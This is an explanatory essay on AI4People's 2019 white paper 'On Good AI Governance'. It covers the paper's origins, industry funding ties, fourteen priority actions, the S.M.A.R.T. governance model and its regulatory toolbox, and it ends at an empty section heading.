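# AI4People's report "On Good AI Governance" (2019): its fourteen priority actions, S.M.A.R.T. model and regulatory toolbox

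## From ethical principles to a governance report, 2018 to 2019

AI4People's *On Good AI Governance* (2019) is a white paper on how governments and companies in Europe should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, led its ten authors, most of them academics. After a chapter of definitions, the paper proposes fourteen priority actions that public bodies and firms could start on at once, a governance model called S.M.A.R.T. (Scalable, Modular, Adaptable, Reflexive and Technologically-savvy), and a toolbox of eleven regulatory instruments. It defines governance as all the formal and informal rules that shape decisions in public life, including law, ethics, markets and social norms.

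### AI4People and the 2018 Ethical Framework

AI4People is a forum of academics, companies, civil society groups and public officials. Atomium-EISMD, a Brussels institute concerned with science, media and democracy, launched it in February 2018 with a three-year programme. Atomium-EISMD traces the idea to a 2017 meeting between its president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford. Floridi later chaired the forum's scientific committee.

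That committee published its first paper, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018), in November 2018. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues compared six existing sets of principles instead of writing another from scratch. These were the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, the general principles of the engineering association IEEE, a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (a Commission advisory body), five principles from a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society. The six documents contain 47 principles in total.

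Floridi and colleagues sorted the 47 principles under four headings that medical ethicists already used: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's power to decide for themselves) and justice (treat people fairly). They then added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how an AI system works and that someone answers for what it does.

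They called the overlap between the six documents "impressive and reassuring". Some of the overlap comes from broad headings. Beneficence, for instance, covers the well-being of all sentient creatures in the Montreal text, the benefit of humanity in the House of Lords text, and the preservation of the environment for future generations in the European Group's text. A regulator weighing a useful service against its harm to animals or the climate could reach a different conclusion depending on which document it followed.

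Floridi and colleagues also worry that society might use AI too little, a concern that many ethics documents of the time treated lightly. Fear, under-investment or clumsy regulation could deprive people of AI's benefits, and they count that loss as a harm to weigh against misuse. Their twenty action points accordingly fall into four groups: to assess, to develop, to incentivise and to support good AI. They include auditing mechanisms for AI systems, a means of redress for people whom AI has wronged, and a new EU agency to supervise AI products. Such proposals need institutions, money and legal powers, which is why the forum turned to governance in its second year.

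### How far the EU's expert group adopted the principles

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Its 52 members came from universities, industry and civil society, and the Commission asked them for non-binding ethics guidelines and separate policy recommendations. In the 2019 white paper, AI4People claims that the group "adopted" AI4People's 2018 guidelines in the first draft of its own ethics guidelines. The AI4People Institute, the non-profit organisation that carries on the forum's work, now makes the larger claim that the group "fully adopted" the framework.

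The claim is largely right for the first draft. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, dated 18 December 2018, lists the same five principles in the same order and credits AI4People with having "proposed and justified" them. A footnote also credits Floridi and colleagues with the word "explicability", where most of the literature used "explainability". (The draft counts 45 surveyed principles, while the paper counts 47.) But the group built its own structure around the five principles. It grounded them in the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, added ten requirements for AI systems and a list of questions for developers, and left public policy, where many of the twenty action points belong, to its second document.

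"Fully adopted" is wrong for the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group agreed it after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft, and it was published on 8 April 2019. It has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It no longer includes beneficence as a principle, though it keeps part of the idea by listing societal and environmental well-being among seven more concrete requirements. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) lists the inclusion of beneficence among the most controversial points that the group discussed. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, was well placed to know because she coordinated the group at the Commission, but she does not set out the arguments on either side.

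Atomium-EISMD also describes the 2018 framework as the expert group's starting point, which cannot be right because the group first met on 28 June 2018, five months before the paper appeared. According to Smuha, the group's first theoretical input was the statement by the European Group on Ethics. That statement was also one of the six documents the AI4People paper drew on, so some of the resemblance between the two efforts comes from a shared source.

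Some of the overlap also comes from shared membership. By Atomium-EISMD's own account, many of AI4People's scientific members, including Floridi, sat on the expert group. This probably explains how the five principles reached an official draft within about three weeks of publication. It also makes the draft poor evidence that independent experts had examined and approved the framework.

### The drafting of the 2019 report

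Atomium-EISMD's *2019 Activities* planned three meetings in Brussels, to present the programme in April, discuss a first paper in July, and present the result at the European Parliament in November. The plan started from the twenty action points and divided the difficulty of governing AI into four "magnitudes of complexity": the interplay of law, markets and social norms, the mix of expertise that decisions require, the dependence of solutions on the field in which AI is used, and the way standards evolve. To illustrate the third, the planners observed that rules for autonomous vehicles scarcely overlap with rules for smart homes or finance, and the finished white paper relies on the same observation.

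On 10 July forum members discussed a draft with people from the European Parliament and the Commission. The draft was titled "Report on Good AI Governance: Principles, Priorities, and Models of Smart Coordination", and its three parts matched the title. As Atomium-EISMD (2019) summarised it, the draft already sorted priorities into the three groups used in the final version and argued the main thesis, that AI needs a "middle-out" arrangement between ordinary legislation and self-regulation. The authors added the toolbox in the four months before they presented the white paper at the European Parliament on 6 November. In the final title, "smart coordination" became the acronym S.M.A.R.T.

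In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. AI4People's report quotes the promise, but Pagallo and his co-authors wanted measures that did not have to wait for legislation. They estimated that even if the EU accepted all the recommendations of its experts on liability for new technologies, amending the law would take three or four years, and they asked what should be done in the meantime.

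### Funding and industry ties

AI4People's founding members were Audi, Elsevier, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Intesa Sanpaolo, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft. Atomium-EISMD names them but doesn't say how much each contributed or who paid for the 2019 white paper. One of the ten authors, Patrice Chazerand, worked for DigitalEurope, a trade association that includes most of the large technology firms. (The white paper misnumbers its affiliations and so also lists Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, under DigitalEurope; the 2018 paper numbers them correctly.) Corporate authorship had shrunk since the first year, when the authors also included one from the internet company Naver and one from IBM.

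Corporate funding of universities is harder to trace. In *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, Williams (2019) found through freedom of information requests that Oxford had received at least £17 million from Google over five years, much of it for technical research. Williams also reports that Facebook planned to give $7.5 million to the Technical University of Munich for a centre on AI ethics. Christoph Luetge, one of the AI4People report's ten authors, taught there.

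The fullest account of such ties concerns the Commission's expert group. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), 26 of its 56 members represented business. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, counted 23 from industry among the final 50, after some members had left and others had replaced them. Both counts give a share of 46 per cent. They may understate the presence of individual firms. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reported that the software company SAP had its own expert in the group and was also represented through DigitalEurope and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

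EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Floridi was its most prominent case. Google and Microsoft funded the Oxford laboratory he headed, and he had declared money from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. He replied that he saw no conflict of interest and did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders".

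This investigation concerns the expert group, not the AI4People white paper, which Floridi did not sign. Neither EUobserver nor Williams mentions AI4People, but one argument in the EUobserver article also applies to it. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto pointed out that money can matter without changing anyone's opinion, because academics who are critical of large technology firms are less likely to apply for posts those firms pay for. A forum with eight corporate founders could attract a friendly selection of experts in the same way. Even if Floridi's reply is entirely true, it does not address that possibility.

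The white paper gives mixed signs of industry influence. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank with Google, Facebook and Microsoft among its corporate members, had proposed "monitored self-regulation", under which industry would make the rules for AI and public bodies would monitor it. AI4People, with the same three companies among its founders, judged this inadequate on its own and wanted an EU oversight agency as well. But it also favoured zones where developers can test AI under relaxed rules, and none of its fourteen actions would prohibit any use of AI. The lack of prohibitions may be significant, because Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who led the expert group's work on "red lines", told both Williams and EUobserver that industry members had pressed to remove such language from the guidelines.

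### Three kinds of regulation

The white paper's argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of regulation. One is top-down regulation, the rules that public authorities make. AI4People includes in it both binding hard law and non-binding soft law, meaning guidance, opinions and codes, such as the opinions of the European Data Protection Board. The white paper's definition, which follows the jurist Hans Kelsen, describes rules that rest mainly on the threat of physical or financial sanctions. Soft law fits this definition poorly, because disregarding an opinion does not in itself lead to a fine. The term works well enough if it means rules issued by a public body, since that covers both hard and soft law.

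In self-regulation, or the "bottom-up" approach, companies or associations voluntarily adopt common rules for themselves, with limited accountability. The report's example is PEGI (Pan-European Game Information), the age-rating system for video games. The games industry set it up amid what the report calls a "moral panic" about games, and console makers built in parental controls to go with the ratings. The report calls the result a "fool-proof shield" for children, which is a large claim to make without evidence on how many parents use the controls or how many children get round them.

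Even so, "On Good AI Governance" holds that self-regulation can "lack resilience", especially when society is divided about the problems and their solutions. It does not explain why, but the PEGI case suggests a reason. Parents, politicians and publishers could broadly agree that young children should not play violent games, and a label combined with a lock was an obvious remedy. There is no such agreement on AI, because some people fear discrimination, others the loss of jobs, and others the loss of human control. A voluntary code can commit its signatories to what they already accept, but it is likely to lose public support once people start asking for something else.

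Co-regulation combines the two. The authors take their definition from the EU's 2010 directive on audiovisual media, which requires at least a legal link between self-regulation and the national legislator. The law sets the framework, private parties work out some of the rules or how to meet them, and a public authority supervises. Their examples include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms and their business users.

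The authors see three ways ethical principles could fit into this. Legislators could turn the principles into hard law, but transparency, for example, might then conflict with intellectual property or national security law. Lawyers could interpret principles and statutes so that they no longer conflict, which means deciding which principles allow exceptions. Or companies and associations could adopt their own values, consistent with the published declarations. The white paper raises several open questions about each option, and the authors do not choose one.

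### The law that already applied to AI

"On Good AI Governance" argues that the expert group's ethics guidelines complemented existing law, and it calls the idea that they were meant to supply the moral basis for legislation a "popular misconception". Self-driving cars are the clearest example. Anyone who tested or used one in the EU in 2019 had to take account of the 1985 directive on defective products, the 1999 directive on the sale of consumer goods, the 2009 directive on motor insurance, and the 2018 regulation on the approval of vehicles. Drones came under a 2018 aviation regulation, two Commission acts, and opinions and guidelines from the European Aviation Safety Agency. The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter stood above all these rules, and the GDPR applied wherever a system processed personal data.

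The High-Level Expert Group on AI took the same view in its December 2018 draft, writing that "no legal vacuum currently exists". The statement is correct in that existing law already covered AI, but it is weaker evidence that the law was adequate. The three directives applied to a self-driving car because it was a product, a purchase and a motor vehicle, just as they would have applied to an ordinary car. That does not settle whether a court could sensibly apply them to an accident caused by a learning system, and the Commission had separate expert groups working on liability at the time.

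AI4People concedes part of this. It accepts that the law has loopholes and that AI brings new dangers, including weaker human control and the removal of human responsibility, which are harder to deal with because they are still emerging. It also says that the level of risk from self-driving cars was hard to determine because data was lacking on how likely accidents are and what they would cost.

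## The fourteen priority actions

AI4People recommended the fourteen actions for governments and companies to take while legal reform takes its course. Each action had to be something "we can reasonably conceive as good, right, or lawful" and had to be possible to start at once. Liability reform did not meet the second condition. The Commission's liability experts had recommended, among other things, changing who must prove fault in court, widening liability without fault, and setting up compensation funds. AI4People considered these measures worthwhile but put them in a later class of priority because they would take three or four years.

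The first part of the rule excludes very little, because the word "or" lets a lawful action qualify even if it does no good. Nearly all the selection therefore depends on speed, which "On Good AI Governance" applies unevenly as a criterion. Its conclusion names the development of new standards as too slow for the list, but it earlier gives new standards as one purpose of the coordination mechanisms, which make up five of the fourteen actions. It also leaves open whether "immediately" means that work can begin at once or that results will follow at once. The first reading would not separate planning a European observatory from drafting a liability bill, since officials could start either within a week.

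The table below lists the actions in the report's order. AI4People states only that the list draws on the 2018 Ethical Framework, so the last column is based on comparing the two texts.

| Group | Action | 2018 action point |
|---|---|---|
| No-regrets (top-down) | National AI strategies in the member states, in support of EU goals and human flourishing | None |
| No-regrets | School, university and workplace courses on the impact of AI, and public awareness activities | 20 |
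| No-regrets | A larger and more coherent European research effort that includes ethics, law and public opinion | 13, 15, 17 |
| No-regrets | "Inclusive innovation" and help with the move to new kinds of jobs, for instance through an AI Adjustment Fund | 11 |
| No-regrets | Support for company boards in taking responsibility for the ethics of their AI | 19 |
| Engagement (bottom-up) | Participatory mechanisms to align AI with society's values and to understand public opinion | 2, 17 |
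| Engagement | A European observatory for AI, as a forum and a monitor | 10 |
| Engagement | Scheduled debate and cooperation across disciplines and sectors | 14 |
| Engagement | Special zones with relaxed rules for testing AI, along with a framework for explaining AI decisions | 16, 4 |
| Coordination (middle-out) | Participatory procedures to align AI with society's values and to understand public opinion | 2, 17 |
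| Coordination | Early ("upstream") cooperation between stakeholders to reduce risks | 6 |
| Coordination | User-driven benchmarking of AI products on the market | 8 |
| Coordination | Incentives for debate and cooperation across disciplines and sectors | 14 |
| Coordination | The European observatory, to consolidate the other mechanisms | 10 |

National strategies are the only priority action with no counterpart in 2018. The EU already expected its member states to write them, so "On Good AI Governance" was endorsing work in progress.

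### No-regrets actions and their origin in climate policy

A no-regrets action is worth taking now however the uncertainties turn out. The idea comes from the early politics of global warming. In January 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker told delegates from more than 40 countries that they probably could not wait for scientists to settle every doubt, but that the first steps should be worth taking for other reasons too (*40-Nation Environmental Panel*, Los Angeles Times). Energy efficiency was the obvious example, because it would cut carbon dioxide emissions and reduce American dependence on foreign oil. Bert Bolin, who chaired the meeting's new climate panel, agreed that efficiency was critically important but said it would not be enough.

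The phrase soon came into political use. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists "no regrets" among the first Bush administration's main principles in the climate negotiations, alongside a refusal to accept binding targets and timetables.

Economists gave the term a stricter meaning. According to the IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of the UN climate panel's third assessment report, such a measure has a negative net cost, meaning that its side benefits outweigh its costs even without counting the climate damage it avoids. The IPCC also mentions a broader reading, under which the measure must not rule out better options later, and warns that most studies had left out some of the costs of implementing such policies.

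AI4People adopted the term "no-regrets" without applying this kind of test. It ties no-regrets actions to sustainable development goals and to capacity building, meaning improving the skills of people and organisations, but it doesn't estimate costs or compare possible futures. More recent work on AI policy has tried to compare possible futures. *AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, uses five scenarios to help select twenty policy options for Europe. The scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement. Bullock (2026) argues on similar grounds for building up the state's capacity to regulate while the effects of AI remain uncertain.

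Some of the five actions meet the IPCC's standard better than others. An adjustment fund does well because it pays out only if people lose their jobs and costs little if they don't. Teaching computer science in schools, which the 2018 paper included under education, would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations. A research programme is harder to judge, since the same money could support other sciences. Whether a national strategy meets the standard depends on its content. AI4People wanted these strategies to convey the "positive vision" of Europe as a global leader in AI, and a government that spent heavily on that vision could well regret it.

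Preston, Mustelin and Maloney raise this objection about opportunity costs, and several others, in *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*. In the literature on adapting to climate change, they found 108 documents with "no regrets" language or close variants of it. Of these, 71 endorsed the approach and only three criticised it. Preston and colleagues argue that few measures really are free of regret, that people mean different things by the term, and that such measures tend to be cautious and soon reach their limits. They also warn of "single action bias", in which demand for further action fades once a government has taken one easy step.

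That last warning applies to AI4People. "On Good AI Governance" says that policymakers must "couple precaution with no-regrets actions", but its list includes only no-regrets actions, and none of them would hold back a dangerous use of AI until someone has shown it to be safe.

### How the less obvious proposals would work

The 2019 descriptions are short, often a single line. Most of the detail is in earlier work by Floridi and colleagues, who described several of the proposals more fully in 2018.

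On company boards, they suggested better training for directors and perhaps an ethics committee with internal auditing powers. This could fit companies with a single board or those where a supervisory board oversees the managers. They also suggested a compulsory "corporate ethical review board" for any organisation that develops or uses AI, which would examine projects at the start and again during deployment. The 2019 action keeps the general aim but leaves out the compulsory board. Neither version specifies whether an ethics committee could stop a product, the power that would matter most if the product were profitable but harmful.

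The European AI Adjustment Fund would follow the model of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps workers after a large company closes or moves production out of the EU. Uitvoering van Beleid SZW's *About the European Globalization Adjustment Fund (EGF)*, a guide from the Dutch agency for social policy programmes, lists job-search help, careers advice, retraining, business start-up support, and training or relocation allowances. The EGF could cover up to 60 per cent of a project's cost.

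A separate fund for AI may not have been necessary. In January 2019, ten months before AI4People presented its white paper, members of the European Parliament voted to open the existing fund to workers displaced by digitalisation and automation, according to EU Reporter. AI4People does not mention the vote. Parliament and the Council agreed on the change only in December 2020, so even widening an existing fund took almost two years, which is faster than the white paper's estimate for liability law but not immediate.

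The model also has a weakness that AI4People does not discuss, which is that it responds to mass redundancies. The old threshold was 500 dismissed workers, and the new rules, in the European Parliament's summary, normally require 200 job losses within four months. Since May 2026 the fund can also help workers who are still employed but at risk of redundancy, according to the Belgian employment ministry's page *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF)*. A threshold of this size suits a factory closure but would miss translators or clerks who lose their work a few at a time at many small firms. Software is at least as likely to cause job losses of this kind.

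The proposal for a European observatory dates from 2018. The observatory would follow developments, host debate, keep a repository of AI literature and software, and issue step-by-step guidelines. In 2019, "On Good AI Governance" added a monitoring role. The observatory would promote tools for real-time monitoring, have experts assess incoming data on how people use AI, and consider whether the findings called for new action. The report also proposed public platforms where teams from different sectors could share the results of their experiments. It does not explain why a company would send the observatory data about its failures. Floridi and colleagues had proposed reporting duties for some stakeholders, modelled on the systems that monitor medicines after their release, but they attached those duties to the oversight agency, which is not among the fourteen actions. Without such duties,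 the observatory would depend on what companies chose to disclose.

"User-driven benchmarking" is based on a scheme that Floridi and colleagues called a "trust comparison index". A new or existing organisation would first agree on measures of how trustworthy AI products are. Every AI product on the market could then show a score next to its price, so that buyers could compare products and developers would compete to make safer ones. The scores might eventually lead to formal certification.

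This might work for a voice assistant, where the buyer is also the person who suffers if it performs badly. It works less well for recruitment software, where the employer is the user but any bias harms the applicants, who cannot compare the product with its rivals. The problem is made worse by a change of wording: where Floridi and colleagues wanted to measure trustworthiness, AI4People's 2019 version has "trust", which customers can place in a product that does not deserve it.

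### Problems with the three groups

The participatory mechanisms, the cross-disciplinary debate and the observatory each appear in two groups, so there are eleven distinct actions. "On Good AI Governance" explains the repetition by describing the coordination mechanisms as "a sort of interface" between the no-regrets actions and the forms of engagement.

The explanation holds best for the observatory, which could plausibly both host a debate and pass the results to the people who write national strategies. It partly holds for cross-disciplinary debate, where one entry covers scheduling the discussion and the other covers incentives for it. The two entries on participation differ in little more than the words "mechanisms" and "procedures". An interface would have to carry a forum's conclusions to a ministry or parliament, but none of the entries explains how. The overlap matters because AI4People's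 main thesis is that AI needs this middle layer, yet only two of the layer's five mechanisms, upstream risk mitigation and benchmarking, are not already in another group.

The label "top-down" also causes difficulty, because AI4People defines top-down law by its sanctions. Strategies, courses, research money, a fund and support for boards are planning and public spending, and no one would face a penalty under any of them. The compulsory review board of 2018 would have come closest to a binding rule, but "On Good AI Governance" leaves out the compulsory part. The white paper later refers to the board action as a way to strengthen "self-regulatory measures", which would make it bottom-up under AI4People's own scheme.

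Special zones have the opposite problem, because only a legislator, or a regulator with powers from one, can suspend traffic law or data protection law for a company. Japan's government created the zones on which the proposal is modelled. AI4People classes them as bottom-up engagement because they would bring scientists and lay people together to see whether people find an AI system acceptable and comfortable to live with. That fairly describes what would happen inside a zone, but it leaves out who has to open one. A later chapter counts the zones among the coordination mechanisms, which fits better.

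The bottom-up group also lacks the one 2018 proposal that was plainly self-regulation, which was codes of conduct for people who work with data and AI, like those for doctors and lawyers. The four forms of engagement are ways to consult, debate and experiment, which may well be useful but do not produce rules that companies adopt for themselves.

### Missing details and missing proposals

None of the fourteen actions has a budget, and almost none has a deadline or a named body to carry it out. The closest to an exception, mentioned under research, is a public consultation on AI in twelve European countries, which Atomium-EISMD planned to coordinate and to report on in July 2020. Floridi and colleagues had been slightly more definite, since six of their twenty points called for financial incentives. The lack of named bodies is the more serious gap in a list of immediate actions, because a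 minister or company director could agree with every item and still assume that someone else would begin.

Seven of the twenty points from 2018 have no counterpart among the fourteen actions. Apart from the codes of conduct, the most important omissions concern what happens after AI has harmed someone. Floridi and colleagues had proposed a means of redress that might include an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints process and compulsory liability insurance for some products, so that unreliable systems would cost more to insure. They had also proposed legal procedures and better court technology for examining algorithmic decisions. Where open disclosure was too risky, developers could use methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The fourteen actions also omit the proposed EU oversight agency.

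The selection rule accounts for some of these gaps, since a new agency and compulsory insurance both need legislation. It does not account for the omission of two points that called only for assessments, which experts could have started straight away. One was to assess whether national courts and other institutions could remedy the harm AI causes, and the other was to assess whether existing regulation had a sufficient basis in ethics.

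Other proposals survived in a weaker form. The 2018 point on risk included audits of AI systems for unfair bias, a shared fund or similar "solidarity mechanism" for severe harms, and early cooperation between stakeholders. The 2019 action keeps only the cooperation. In the 2018 point on participation, Floridi and colleagues wanted the public to help decide which tasks society should not delegate to AI at all. The 2019 list mentions participatory mechanisms twice but omits that question.

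Some of the missing proposals appear later in the white paper. The oversight agency appears in the S.M.A.R.T. model and as the last of the eleven regulatory tools. Another tool, out-of-court dispute resolution, covers part of what redress would have done, and codes of conduct appear in the white paper's model of adaptable law. The ombudsperson and the procedures for examining algorithms in court do not return.

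## The S.M.A.R.T. model and the regulatory toolbox

The S.M.A.R.T. model is AI4People's proposal for how laws, voluntary rules and public bodies should work together on AI. It builds on the middle-out approach, which Pagallo, Casanovas and Madelin (2019), who also co-wrote the white paper, explained more fully in a companion article, *The middle-out approach*. They borrowed the term from computer science, where a designer can start from intermediate components instead of the overall goal or the smallest parts. In law, the intermediate part is whatever connects legislation to the rules that companies make for themselves.

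### Primary and secondary rules

A government designing that connection has to decide how much to leave to markets, social norms and technology. "On Good AI Governance" cites the EU's 2000 directive on electronic money as an example of failure. New forms of payment such as PayPal soon made it outdated, and legislators had to pass another directive in 2009.

The government also has to choose the right mix of legal rules. "On Good AI Governance" follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in dividing these into primary and secondary rules. Primary rules govern conduct directly, as a speed limit does. Secondary rules determine which primary rules count as valid law (recognition), who may make or amend them (change) and who settles disputes about them (adjudication). For example, a law that lets a minister raise the speed limit in a test area is a secondary rule.

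Pagallo and colleagues argue that complex technology makes secondary rules more important. This is plausible, because a legislator who cannot foresee what drones will do in five years can still decide who may change the rules on drones, and by what procedure.

### The GDPR as an example, and its limits

The report's main example of a middle-out law is the GDPR. Article 5(1) sets six principles for handling personal data: lawfulness, fairness and transparency; purpose limitation; data minimisation; accuracy; storage limitation; and integrity and confidentiality. Under Article 5(2), the data controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must be able to show that it follows them.

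The controller has to choose most of the means of compliance itself. Article 24 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", Article 25 requires data protection by design, and Article 32 covers security, including encryption, recovery after an incident and regular testing. A hospital and a small online shop must therefore follow the same principles, but the hospital needs stronger security because a leak of medical records would do more harm.

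Secondary rules support this arrangement. Articles 60 and 61 coordinate the national authorities so that the law does not develop differently in each country. Article 36 requires a controller to consult the authority before starting any processing that would be high-risk without safeguards. Articles 77 onwards provide for complaints and court action, and Article 80 lets organisations act on people's behalf.

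AI4People nevertheless concludes that this design "hardly fits the challenges of AI", for four reasons:

- No list of enforceable principles covered all fields of AI in the way that Article 5(1) covers personal data. This was true in 2019, but a legislature could have written one, and the white paper itself stresses how far the existing declarations agreed.
- AI affects other fundamental rights and can discriminate. The GDPR's content is therefore too narrow for AI, but its design may not be, since a legislature could also make companies prove that their systems do not discriminate.
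- The rules on AI already differed between cars, drones, health care and finance. Yet the GDPR applies in all these fields alongside their own rules.
- Companies' own arrangements for governing AI were still at an early stage. This is the most serious practical difficulty, because a duty to prove compliance achieves little if companies do not know how to test their systems.

The point about companies is missing from the companion article, and it counts against the white paper's own conclusion. AI4People wants a model closer to self-regulation than the GDPR, but if companies are not ready for the freedom the GDPR gives them, they are unlikely to be ready for more.

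### The rival proposal: monitored self-regulation

Renda (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described how "monitored self-regulation", proposed by the Centre for European Policy Studies, would apply to the EU's ethics guidelines. The Commission would assess current AI services and how they were likely to develop, and would consider stronger measures, such as co-regulation, only if those services seemed unlikely to comply. Renda argued that most AI applications raised no significant ethical dilemma and that early standards could lock the industry into a poor technical path.

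Pagallo and colleagues object that a model for AI has to take account of binding law, both old and new. This is only partly fair, because Renda kept the GDPR, the EU directive on network security and a set of fundamental principles binding, and wanted the strictest ethical standards to apply to AI that public administrations buy.

The white paper also says that monitored self-regulation and an EU oversight agency "fit hand in glove", so the remaining disagreement is largely about timing. AI4People wants such an agency as part of the model, while Renda would wait for signs of failure before adding new rules.

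### Adaptable law, test zones and an oversight agency

The white paper proposes the coordination mechanisms from its list of priority actions instead of a GDPR for AI, and would support them with adaptable laws, test zones and the agency.

Its example of an adaptable law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, known as the P2B (platform-to-business) Regulation. This protects businesses that depend on online platforms, such as a hotel that takes bookings through a travel site. It covers how platforms rank businesses, when they may suspend them, and how they handle complaints and mediation. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Commission must also monitor the regulation's effects and encourage codes of conduct, and representative associations can take platforms to court.

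AI4People hoped that laws of this kind could be adjusted to each sector and allow "fast-to-market rule-making", with binding requirements that could be changed at any time. It had no results to support this, because the P2B Regulation applied only from 12 July 2020, eight months after the white paper appeared. The regulation's first review was due in January 2022, but the European Commission's *First preliminary review on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2023) came twenty months after that date.

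The test zones follow Japan's special zones, or Tokku, each of which concerned particular laws in one place:

| Place | Year | Area of law |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuoka | 2003 | Road traffic |
| Kansai | 2005 | Radio |
| Kyoto | 2008 | Data protection |
| Tsukuba | 2011 | Safety governance and tax |
| Sagami | 2013 | Road traffic on highways |

The white paper also mentions a large self-driving pilot that Sweden sponsored in 2016, tests on German motorways, and a drone zone that opened in Antwerp's harbour in January 2019. Such trials could supply the missing accident data. But AI4People does not report the results from any of these zones or whether any of them led to a change in the law. Nor does it set a minimum level of protection inside a zone. Renda also recommends regulatory sandboxes, but says they should not compromise users' safety or fundamental rights.

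AI4People would have the oversight agency both supervise AI products and act as a meta-regulator that helps existing authorities, such as those for data protection, "to do AI right". Supervising products requires inspectors and the power to order changes, but experts and published guidance could be enough for helping other regulators. The white paper does not specify which powers the agency would have.

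### What the five letters mean

"Scalable" means that the model can handle more work if governments add resources to the coordination mechanisms, and that governments can add layers of oversight. The idea comes from computing, where extra servers let a website serve more visitors, but it applies only partly to government. More staff would help an observatory read more accident reports, but would not settle a disagreement between carmakers and cyclists about how much risk is acceptable.

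AI4People does not define "modular", but says that the model is "decomposable" and can therefore respect the differences between fields. Pagallo and colleagues explain the term more clearly. Engineers divide a design into parts to make it manageable, and policies could likewise be separate units that combine into a larger system. A government could then revise its drone rules without reopening its rules on medical software.

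"Adaptable" means oversight should be flexible enough to cope with the uncertainties of innovation. Here the white paper draws on a model that Blasimme and Vayena developed for biomedicine and AI. Their model also calls for regular monitoring and for including everyone affected in decisions, but neither has its own letter in S.M.A.R.T.

AI4People claims that "adding resources" to the coordination mechanisms can address scalability, modularity and adaptability. This is doubtful for modularity, which depends on how legislators divide up the rules.

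The white paper defines "reflexive" in a single line, as the "sound scrutiny, assessment and evaluation of risks". *Law, Socio-Legal Governance, the Internet of Things, and Industry 4.0* (Casanovas, de Koker and Hashmi, 2022), which extends the model, quotes a more demanding definition from other researchers, under which a reflexive organisation also reorganises itself after examining its own performance. A regulator that assessed companies' risks but never its own mistakes would meet the white paper's definition but not this later one.

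The white paper applies the term "technologically-savvy" to oversight but does not explain it further. It presumably means that regulators should employ people who understand AI. That is sensible, but technology companies want the same people and can usually pay them more, and the white paper does not discuss how public bodies would recruit them.

### The eleven tools

AI4People offers the toolbox to illustrate how the model works. Most of its entries are a line or two long and refer back to earlier chapters. The report suggests that regulators could sort the tools into hard law, policies, soft law and ethics, but does not sort them itself. The table below arranges the tools roughly from voluntary to binding and expands the shortest descriptions.

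| Group | Tool | Plain definition |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Digital innovation hubs | Research centres and open labs where companies can try out AI |
| Voluntary cooperation | Innovation deals | Arrangements for examining whether an existing rule blocks a useful innovation |
| Technical methods | Compliance through design and by design | Building legal requirements into products and working processes |
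| Technical methods | Regulatory ontologies, interoperability and ontology design patterns | Shared definitions of legal concepts that computers can process, with reusable templates |
| Technical methods | Regulatory computing architectures | Linked data systems that help people to apply rules and check compliance |
| Voluntary or required by law | Standardisation, verification and impact assessment | Common standards, checks against them, and studies of likely harm |
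| Voluntary or required by law | Monitoring functions | Regular scrutiny of AI in use and of its effects |
| Voluntary or required by law | Online and alternative dispute resolution | Mediation and similar procedures outside the courts |
| Binding law and public bodies | Regulatory sandboxes | Limited trials under relaxed or supervised rules |
| Binding law and public bodies | Principles and legal schemes | The basic concepts and plans of action in statutes and regulations |
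| Binding law and public bodies | Oversight agency | An EU body that evaluates AI and assists other regulators |

Renda describes innovation deals more fully than AI4People does. A developer challenges an existing rule by showing that a different business model would bring greater benefits and protect users better than the one the rule was written for, and the deal can then lead to a trial. AI4People instead connects innovation deals with benchmarking and the P2B Regulation, neither of which involves this kind of challenge.

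In computing, an ontology is a formal description of concepts and the relations between them. An aviation authority may call a company an "operator" while a data protection authority calls it a "controller". A regulatory ontology would record that both words can refer to the same company, so that the two authorities' computers could exchange files without confusion.

A regulatory computing architecture would use such definitions to connect legal rules with data about what a system is doing. It could, for example, alert an official when a drone enters a restricted area. AI4People expects such architectures to be only partly automated, with people designing and monitoring them.

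That caution is justified. Pagallo and colleagues cite digital rights management, the software that restricts the copying of films and music, as an example of law and technology working together. Renda cites the same software as a warning, because code often cannot handle the exceptions that copyright law allows.

### An illustration: a delivery-drone trial

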